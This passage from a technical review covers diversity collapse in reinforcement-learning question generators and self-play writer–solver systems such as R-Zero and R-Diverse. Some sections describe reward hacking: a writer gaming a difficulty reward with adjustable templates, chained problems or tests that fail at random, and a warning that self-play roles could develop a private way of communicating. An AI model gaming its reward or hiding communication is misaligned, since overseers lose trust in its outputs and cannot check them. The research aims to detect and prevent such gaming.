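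One version, which had no summary step and only the question reward, did become more varied than its starting point. Its Self-BLEU fell from 48.44 to 43.04, but its most probable questions matched the human ones slightly less well, with BLEU falling from 18.52 to 17.97. One would expect both changes if proportional rewards spread probability over many weaker questions.

These Self-BLEU scores compare only questions about the same passage and answer, so they measure candidate narrowing. The experiment doesn't show whether the new objective would stop a generator from asking the same question about every passage.

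### Keeping every output that passes

Reward-proportional training ignores how common each question was in the starting model. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) chose as their target the starting model with every failing output removed, which keeps the remaining questions in their original proportions. Dymetman, one of the co-authors, later analyzed this filtered model.

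Suppose we replace the rewards of the four invented questions with pass or fail, using a pass mark of 0.55. Specific C fails, and the other three keep their relative proportions, so the generic question gets 8%, Specific A 50% and Specific B 42%.

Training toward this target requires a measure of distance from it. Forward KL heavily penalizes a policy for losing passing outputs, and reverse KL for producing failing ones. Kruszewski and colleagues used the α-divergence, which moves smoothly from the forward version at α = 0 to the reverse version as α approaches 1. In training, it amounts to replacing the reward with

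> ( target probability / current probability )^(1 − α) − 1

The researchers capped this value at 10 to keep rare outputs from causing huge updates. The table shows the values for a policy that has already drifted toward the generic question.

| Question | Target | Current policy | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 8% | 60% | −0.86 | −0.63 | −0.002 |
| Specific A | 50% | 10% | 4.00 | 1.24 | 0.002 |
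| Specific B | 42% | 20% | 1.08 | 0.44 | 0.001 |
| Specific C (fails) | 0% | 10% | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0, training lowers the probability of the generic question, even though it passes, because the policy generates it too often. At α = 0.999, all passing questions get nearly the same value, so the method behaves like ordinary pass-or-fail reinforcement learning and no longer corrects the drift.

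Calculating the target probability requires knowing how often the starting model passes on each problem. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated this from the four outputs they were already generating for each problem. Using 128 outputs from the starting model gave no clear benefit.

They tested the method on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The starting model had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 10,000 problems. They then generated 256 proofs for each of 200 new problems.

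| Training | One attempt correct | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Training with GRPO made the model's single attempts more reliable, but the model could no longer solve some problems. On one problem where the researchers compared the models' outputs, the GRPO model gave the same proof 16 times. With α = 0.25, the model solved more problems in 256 attempts than any other version, but its success rate on a single attempt was eight points lower than with GRPO. Some intermediate settings offer a better compromise, such as α = 0.9, which kept nearly all of the starting model's coverage and most of GRPO's gain in accuracy.

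The advantage over a strong KL penalty is small: 88.5% against 87.0%, a difference of three problems. Kruszewski and colleagues note that low values of α are unstable without the cap, and that they tested only one task and one starting model.

The filtered target limits how much more likely any question can become. If a share Z of the starting model's questions pass, removing the rest multiplies a question's probability by at most 1/Z. Human raters judged 67% of the questions from Xie and colleagues' supervised model answerable. If a scorer passed 67% of the questions on every passage, the share of "what year" questions could rise from 11.2% to at most 17%. Xie and colleagues' reinforcement learning raised it to 45.0%.

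Because of the same property, the method can't repair a starting model that is already generic. Rao and Daumé III's supervised generator would produce "What are the dimensions?" at least as often as before, as long as the question passed.

### Retraining only the output layer

Honda and colleagues repaired captioning models after reinforcement learning had narrowed their vocabulary. They suspected that the models still recognized the details in a picture and had only stopped using the words for them. So they froze everything except the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and retrained that layer on human captions. This took one pass through the data, about ten minutes on a single GPU.

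In a second version, they gave more weight to the words that reinforcement learning had suppressed. During retraining, they multiplied the new layer's word probabilities by those of the frozen original model, and trained the product to match the human captions. Suppose people use "parked" and "docked" equally often in some context, but the frozen model gives "parked" 90% and "docked" 10%. For the product to be equal for both words, the new layer has to give "docked" 90%.

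That would overcorrect if the new layer then wrote captions alone. The researchers tried two solutions. One raises the frozen model's probabilities to a small power during retraining, which weakens its influence. With a power of 0.1, the new layer only has to give "docked" a probability of 55%. The other solution keeps the product when the model writes captions.

| Transformer captioning model | Different words used | Right image ranked first | CIDEr |
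|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 935 | 26.5% | 112.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 753 | 26.6% | 127.7 |
| Mixed loss | 1,083 | 27.3% | 123.8 |
| Output layer retrained | 1,458 | 30.6% | 118.7 |
| Output layer retrained with weighting | 1,776 | 32.5% | 103.1 |
| The same, writing with the product | 1,964 | 33.5% | 107.3 |

The repaired models' questions were clearly more specific than those from the model never trained with reinforcement learning. This supports the researchers' suspicion, since the frozen layers must have contained details that the old output layer left out.

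The fall in CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions, overstates the loss of quality. A correct rare word doesn't raise the score if the reference captions lack it. Human captions scored only 88.4 when compared with other people's captions of the same image. Raters who compared outputs for 50 images found the weighted version more specific than the model before the repair (3.34, where 3 means equally specific) and about as correct (4.45 against 4.42) and fluent (4.84 against 4.83).

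A similar repair might work for a question generator that has stopped using unusual verbs and nouns, though this experiment tested only captions. It would probably help less with a template such as "what year was [name] founded?", which already uses the right names. The human questions also need to be specific. Retraining on QuAC would again teach the generator to ask "Are there any other interesting aspects about this article?", although the weighted version would learn less from that question if the frozen model already gave it a high probability.

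### Changing the decoding

Decoding is the easiest part to change because changing it requires no training. *Diverse Beam Search* divides the beam into groups and lowers a word's score if an earlier group has already used that word at the same position. This encourages the groups to diverge early, which makes the beam less likely to return five versions of one question that differ only in their endings.

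Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the smallest set of words that together reach a chosen probability, such as 95%. This excludes the many unlikely words that produce most nonsense. *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* first limits the choice to the 20 most probable words and then applies the 95% rule. It uses this method for questions and greedy decoding for answers.

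*A Well-Composed Text is Half Done! Composition Sampling for Diverse Conditional Generation* (2022) compares these methods on question generation. Its results include BLEU for the top question, BLEU for the best of several questions, and Self-BLEU.

| Decoding | Top question | Best of several | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse beam search | 13.38 | 18.30 | 74.80 |
| Nucleus sampling, PEGASUS model | 12.05 | 24.72 | 30.64 |
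| Nucleus sampling, FROST model | 10.64 | 22.49 | 25.50 |

Diverse beam search still produced very similar questions. Nucleus sampling produced far more varied ones, and the best of them came much closer to the human question, but its top question was worse. The paper's own method, composition sampling, first samples the names and other entities that a question should mention, then uses beam search to write the question. This varies what the question is about without adding randomness to its grammar. When Gou and colleagues re-evaluated the method, it scored 16.50 for the top question and 58.99 for Self-BLEU.

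These differences are much larger than the gap between PPO and Ren et al.'s objective, but they often matter little when the questions are used as training data. In *Consecutive Question Generation via Dynamic Multitask Learning* (2022), replacing beam search with nucleus sampling improved the main score by less than one point on each of three tasks.

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* reports a larger comparison, in which the researchers generated about 87,600 questions with each of 13 decoding settings and trained a QA model on each set. F1 on SQuAD ranged from 80.7 with greedy decoding to 83.2 with nucleus sampling. Beam search with a width of 5 reached 83.0, and diverse beam search, at six strengths, scored between 80.8 and 82.5.

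Decoding may have mattered so little because the generator wrote one question for each answer that a person had chosen, so the answers already guaranteed variety. In another test, F1 was 69.7 when the answers were only named entities and 82.6 when they came from a model trained to select answers. For an answer-agnostic generator, decoding also affects which facts the questions cover, so it could matter more.

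### Filtering instead of training on the score

A team can also leave the supervised generator unchanged, generate many questions with it, and use the QA model only to choose which to keep, as Hosking and Riedel suggested.

The researchers who compared the 13 decoding settings also tested filtering, using six QA models that differed only in their random starting points. One filter kept a question only if all six models gave the target answer. Another method kept a question if at least five models gave the target answer. If fewer did but at least two models agreed with each other, the method replaced the target with their answer. It discarded all other questions. The table shows F1 for QA models trained on the results. The hard test contains questions people wrote to fool a strong QA model.

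| Selection | Questions kept | SQuAD | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 566,730 | 82.6 | 32.8 |
| Generator's own confidence | 566,725 | 83.1 | 34.8 |
| All six models correct | 250,188 | 86.2 | 40.3 |
| Answers replaced where models agree | 528,694 | 87.0 | 44.6 |

Selection therefore improved the training data much more than decoding did. Some of the benefit on the hard test depended on having enough questions. When every method kept 15,000 questions, selecting those that all six models answered correctly scored 31.0 on that test, slightly below the 31.8 from selecting by the generator's own confidence. A strict answerability filter removes hard questions along with bad ones, and replacing the answers saves some of them.

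A filter with a fixed pass mark produces exactly the filtered model that Kruszewski and colleagues aimed at, so it has the same limit on how far a generic question can spread. If two thirds of the questions pass, the generator needs 1.5 attempts on average for each one kept. A team can also fine-tune the generator on the questions that pass, which Kruszewski and colleagues show is a form of forward KL training toward the same target. The generator can overfit to these questions because the pool is finite.

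Keeping only the highest-scoring question is much riskier than using a pass mark. In the four-question example, the supervised model generates the generic question only 5% of the time, but that question has the highest reward. A team that generates 16 questions and keeps the best will therefore keep the generic one whenever it appears at least once, which happens 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

Filtering also makes it easy to compare questions across passages. Without needing a new reward, a team could cap how often any opening appears in the final set, or discard questions that a retrieval model can't match to their own passage.

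### Questions that decoding cannot recover

Every decoding method and filter works with the probabilities that the policy provides. If a question has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random samples is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With the KL penalty at β = 0.05, Specific C had a probability of 0.2%, so a team that drew 1,000 samples would have an 86% chance of finding it at least once. If further training lowered that probability to one in a billion, the team would need about a billion samples.

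Methods for increasing variety don't fix the drift toward generic questions. After reinforcement learning, Honda and colleagues' captioning model typically put 99% of the probability on just five words at each step. Nucleus sampling with a 95% threshold would choose only among those five.

Raising the temperature makes the other words more likely, whether or not they are useful. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and then rescales the results. Suppose the five top words share their 99% evenly, and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other 9,500 or so words. Those other words would then receive 81% of the probability. The model could write "docked" again, but most of its words would be nonsense.

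The Lean experiment shows the same limit with real outputs. On single attempts, the model trained with GRPO did much better than the model it was trained from, but the original model had overtaken it by 16 attempts. After 256 attempts, the trained model had solved 11 fewer of the 200 problems than the original. A team in that position would do better to sample from an earlier checkpoint.

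## Question writers trained against a solver that is also learning

In most of the experiments so far, the scorer stayed fixed while the question generator trained. Since 2025, researchers have also trained the generator, or question writer, against a second model, the solver, which tries to answer the writer's problems and then trains on them. The writer therefore has to keep adjusting as the solver gets stronger. The aim is to improve the solver at mathematics or programming without problems written by people.

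These writers usually get no passage, only a fixed instruction to write a new and difficult problem. When the input never changes, generic collapse and candidate narrowing become the same failure, in which the writer keeps producing one kind of problem.

### From answerable to answerable half the time

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a loop that several later papers modify. It starts with two copies of the same base model and repeats three steps:

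1. The writer trains for five updates. For each new question, the frozen solver gives ten answers, and the writer's reward depends on how many of them agree.
2. The trained writer produces 8,000 questions. The system keeps those where three to seven of the solver's ten answers match the most common one.
3. The solver trains on these questions for 15 updates, treating its own most common answer as correct.

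If s is the share of answers that match the most common one, the writer's reward is

> min(s, 1 − s)

Huang and colleagues publish this as 1 − 2|s − ½|, doubling the formula so that it runs from 0 to 1. They justify the target of one half with a result that links how much the solver can still improve to p(1 − p), where p is its chance of success. That product is largest when p is one half.

An answerability reward would be highest at s = 1. Under the new reward, "what year did this happen?" would earn nothing on the Hastings passage, because the solver would answer 1066 every time. This discourages the easiest generic questions, but the reward still doesn't depend on what a question is about.

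R-Zero adds a penalty to keep its questions varied. It groups questions in the same batch when their BLEU overlap is above about 0.5, then subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward of every question in that group. Without the penalty, the solver's average score on mathematics tests fell from 49.07 to 45.76.

### How one template can earn nearly the full reward

Suppose a question writer asks only for products of two large numbers. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives long multiplication as an example, but the figures here are invented.

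| Digits in each number | Share of answers that agree | min(s, 1 − s) | R-Zero's doubled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The writer can earn the maximum by using seven-digit numbers. If all 128 questions in a batch had the same wording, they would form one group, and the penalty of 128/128 would reduce the reward to zero. But the writer could put the multiplication into 32 different stories, such as crates of screws or rows of seats, and use each story four times. If the stories differ enough in wording, each group has only four questions, the penalty is 4/128, and the reward is 0.97. The next batch can reuse the same stories. When the solver gets better at multiplying seven-digit numbers, the writer can move to eight-digit numbers.

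R-Zero's real output had a similar problem. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* sorted generated questions into 128 topic groups by their embeddings. The base model's questions fell into 89 groups, but after R-Zero training they fell into only 65. One group held 951 questions, almost two fifths of the sample. Nearly all the questions in that group asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another, with small changes to the polynomials.

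### Repetition that the batch penalty missed

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tracked both the penalty and the repetition it was supposed to prevent. During R-Zero training, the questions became more similar to those from earlier rounds and to others in the same round, even though the falling average penalty suggested growing variety.

As a separate check, GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. It judged 71% of the questions to be duplicates at first and 84% later. The increase is more informative than the percentages themselves, which are probably too high because GPT-4o was instructed to count two problems as duplicates if they used the same technique and to lean toward "duplicate" when in doubt.

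Li and colleagues trace the repetition to two gaps in the penalty. It has no memory of earlier batches, and it compares the wording of questions instead of the reasoning they require. They illustrate the wording problem with three questions from different rounds, all asking how many ways the letters of "MATHEMATICS" can be arranged with no two vowels adjacent. These questions are a better example of the missing memory, because their BLEU overlap is roughly 0.5 to 0.6 and R-Zero would have grouped all three if they had been in one batch. Another pair shows the wording problem more clearly. One question is about painting ten houses in a row with three colors, and the other has a mayor assigning ten colors to 20 numbered houses. In both, neighboring houses must differ, and the same method solves them.

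R-Diverse closes the first gap with a memory bank, which stores an embedding of every earlier question that passed the difficulty filter. Each new question gets the penalty

> 0.5 × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

If the closest earlier question has a similarity of 0.9 and the average similarity is 0.35, the penalty is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. R-Diverse uses the undoubled reward, which can't exceed 0.5, so the penalty removes at least half of it. The first term discourages copies of a single earlier question, and the second discourages questions from areas the writer has already covered heavily.

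R-Diverse addresses the second gap by having a coding model translate each question into a short Python program that solves it. The program turns the question's numbers into inputs and replaces names such as "apples" with plain variables. R-Diverse then compares embeddings of the programs. All 32 multiplication stories should become nearly the same one-line program, so the batch penalty would put them in one group and cancel the reward.

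The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for solvers that started from Qwen3-4B.

| | Before training | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 42.58 | 49.07 | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse | 42.58 | 50.68 | 52.59 |

After three rounds each, R-Diverse led R-Zero by only 1.6 points. The usual comparison, 52.59 for R-Diverse against 49.07 for R-Zero, includes two more rounds of training for R-Diverse. The gap widened in later rounds, as R-Zero lost almost all of its gain and R-Diverse kept improving. With Qwen3-8B, R-Zero fell from 54.69 to 53.1 between rounds three and five, while R-Diverse rose from 55.40 to 56.46.

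R-Diverse also mixes earlier questions into the solver's training data, where they make up 30% of the total. Removing this replay lowered the 4B model's average score to 51.18. Going back to comparing wording lowered it to 50.50, and removing the memory component lowered it to 49.62.

By this strict standard, GPT-4o still judged 53% of the questions to be duplicates under R-Diverse, down from 59%. The true rate may be higher, because GPT-4o saw only the neighbors that an embedding search had picked, and the question writer had been trained to keep its questions apart in that kind of embedding.

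Wrong answer labels could also contribute to R-Zero's decline, since the solver learns from its own majority vote, but they can't be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues had Gemini label the questions and found that the 4B model's share of correct majority answers fell from 71.0% in the first round to 42.2% in the fourth. The 4B model kept improving until only 48.8% of its labels were correct, while a model with 0.6 billion parameters started to decline when 70.6% were still correct. Huang and colleagues suspect a loss of diversity. R-Diverse's results support this, since it kept the majority vote and avoided the decline.

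### Topic counts and missing words

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* uses a simpler kind of memory. Its method, Prism, keeps a running count of how often the writer has visited each of the 128 topic groups and carries the count from one round to the next. The reward is

> difficulty score × (1 + 5 × exp(−visits to this group ÷ average visits))

A question's difficulty score is multiplied by 6 if its group is unvisited, by 2.8 if the group has an average count, and by 1.03 if the group has five times the average. A question that is too easy or too hard still earns zero, however rare its topic.

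Prism's questions covered 107 of the 128 groups. This is good evidence that the count changed what the writer asked, although the reward and the evaluation used the same groups. The evidence that it also improved the solver is weaker. On the 500-question MATH-500 test, Prism's solver scored 81.02% and R-Zero's scored 79.60%, a difference of about seven questions. With a weight of 1 or 8 instead of 5, accuracy fell below R-Zero's. Gains on two other tests were larger, at almost four points.

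*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged but bans a random 15% or 25% of the tokens in the writer's vocabulary for each batch, except those it needs for formatting. If the writer relies on one stock phrase, the ban will often remove part of it, and the writer can't settle on a fixed substitute because the ban changes with the next batch.

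They also measured ordinary R-Zero. Measures of meaning and of how much a model could learn from the questions showed most of the narrowing between the first and second rounds. Self-BLEU stayed flat, so a team watching only that score would have missed the change.

Unlike the writer in the multiplication example, the writer they measured did not keep the difficulty right. With Qwen3-8B, the solver's average agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.92 in one round, so most questions had become too easy to earn much reward. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the writer's questions fell within the target range of 0.3 to 0.7, compared with 17.6% under a 25% ban. The writer was repeating itself without earning a high reward. Huang and colleagues had found that R-Zero's questions became harder over time, but they tested only questions that had passed the difficulty filter.

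The ban raised the 8B solver's average from 39.4 to 43.8. Most of the gain came from three short competition tests, and on one of them the ordinary R-Zero score had a standard error of 7.7 points. With the 4B model, banning 15% of tokens raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3, while banning 25% lowered it to 36.5. When an 8B writer trained with a 4B solver, the ban lowered the score by 1.4 points.

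A separate test gives better evidence that the questions themselves improved. Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from the 8B runs, kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. The model trained on questions written under the ban averaged 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the model trained on ordinary R-Zero questions.

### Entropy when one model does both jobs

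*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a single model both to propose coding tasks and to solve them. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) measured the entropy per token of 3B and 7B versions of this model during training. Entropy fell in both, but it fell less in the 3B model when they let it keep proposing tasks without updating it for doing so. At both sizes, entropy stayed higher when the model was proposing tasks than when it was solving them.

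These results don't fit well with a simple account of collapse, in which the writer finds a few rewarding templates, loses variety, and leaves the solver with nothing new to learn. Entropy fell even without any updates for writing, so learning to solve problems must cause part of the drop. The proposed tasks also kept getting harder, so the writer had not settled on one easy template.

But the results don't show that the writer avoided collapse either. Inventing a problem involves more free choices than solving it, so we'd expect the writer to have higher entropy from the start. Questions built from a single template can also have high entropy. In the multiplication example, a writer that picks each digit at random has 3.3 bits of entropy at every digit, even though every question tests the same skill.

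Chae and colleagues suggest that entropy falls faster in ordinary self-play because the model gets two sets of updates. The writer's reward could also be responsible, because the frozen version removed both the reward and the extra updates. They also tried a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, as in R-Zero. This reward barely changed entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%.

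A solver whose answers become less varied can create a separate problem for the writer. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one training method made the solver nearly deterministic, and its success rates clustered at 0 and 1. This left few partly solvable questions for the writer to aim for. With R-Zero's reward, a solver that always gives the same answer to a question has s = 1 on every question, whether or not the answer is right. This may partly explain why agreement rose so sharply in Dineen and colleagues' runs.

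### The one-parameter argument

Wei and colleagues argue that a good enough writer could stop the solver's progress even with a well-designed difficulty reward. In their system, one model adds bugs to real software and then tries to repair them. If eight repair attempts have a success rate of s, a valid bug earns

> 1 − 1.8s, or −0.8 if every attempt fails

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average reward is

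> 1 − 1.8 × ( p + (1 − p)⁸ )

The last term is the chance that all eight attempts fail. The formula peaks at p = 0.26, close to the paper's estimate of about 0.2. Harder bugs would earn a higher reward if all eight attempts didn't fail so often.

The argument then needs four premises:

- The reward depends on the success rate and includes nothing for variety.
- Some family of problems has a setting that controls difficulty, such as the number of digits in a multiplication.
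- The solver can't master the whole family, however long it trains.
- The writer is capable of finding this setting and adjusting it.

If all four hold, the writer can earn its maximum reward by continually increasing the number of digits to keep the solver's success rate at the best level. Under this strategy, which Wei and colleagues call "tunnel-vision", the solver learns little beyond multiplication.

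The writer can also chain several moderately hard problems and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver gets each problem right 80% of the time, it completes a chain of six 26% of the time. Once the solver reaches 90% on each problem, a chain of 13 brings the completion rate back to about 25%.

They describe an even stronger strategy for writers that control the tests, which is to write a test that fails at random with a chosen probability. This gives the ideal success rate whatever the solver does. An ambiguous question could have a similar effect in R-Zero if half the solver's answers followed each reading. The effect would probably not last, because training on the majority answer would push the solver toward one reading.

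The argument is theoretical, and the experiments give the fourth premise little support. Wei and colleagues replaced the difficulty reward with one that checked only whether a bug was valid, and the results were almost as good. They suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the writer to learn much from. The prompt made more difference. When prompted only to produce bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Prompting it to remove large pieces of code or restore old versions worked better. R-Zero's polynomial questions look more like tunnel vision, although its writer didn't keep them at the target difficulty.

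Wei and colleagues propose three precautions. Writers should work from large collections of real code or documents. Training should stop before the writer moves far from the behavior its instructions describe. Developers should not use self-play to improve a model's natural language unless the model also keeps training on human language, because the two roles could develop a private way of communicating.

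R-Diverse and Prism remove the first premise by making the reward depend on what the writer has already asked. That should discourage longer multiplications, which reduce to the same program. Chains may be harder to detect, since a chain of 13 different problems has a different program from a chain of six.

### What carries over to answerability rewards

The main weakness in both settings is that each question's reward is almost independent of the other questions, so a memory of past questions should help passage-based generators too. The memory could compare questions with their names and dates replaced by placeholders, instead of comparing programs.

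In Xie and colleagues' training, the SpanBERT scorer stayed fixed, so "what year" questions kept the same advantage throughout. A solver that is also training learns from the questions it sees, so a question repeated word for word soon becomes too easy to earn a reward. This makes it harder for the generator to rely on a single stock question, but it can still earn rewards with a template whose difficulty it can adjust.

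R-Zero also uses the solver's majority vote as the training label, in place of a known answer. Like Xie and colleagues' confidence reward, the vote doesn't check whether the answer is right. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

Finally, the questions here are training data that nobody has to read. R-Zero can discard thousands of bad ones, and its solver still gained more than six points in three rounds from questions, most of which GPT-4o judged to be repeats. A pupil would notice the repetition, so a rising solver score is poor evidence that a writer's questions are varied enough for people.

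*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of reward. The writer receives an answer, searches for facts about it and writes a question. The system discards the question unless the solver can answer it correctly from the documents the writer found. The solver then tries again without those documents, using its own searches, and the writer's reward is the share of those attempts that fail.

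This design could reward generic questions. "What year did this happen?" might pass the first check, because the documents show which event "this" refers to. Without the documents, the solver could only guess, so the writer would get nearly the maximum reward. Lu and colleagues add unrelated documents to the first check to make it more realistic. That should also catch some generic questions, because several documents with different dates would make "this" ambiguous.

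Other ways of tying questions to sources also look promising. In *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026), the question writer builds questions from chains of linked facts. During training, its questions became harder and a larger share of them were valid. But *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (November 2026) still treats the loss of task diversity as an open problem in areas where no program can check an answer. It warns that question writers in these areas tend to produce tidy, familiar tasks rather than rare and demanding ones, such as ones involving subtle metaphors.
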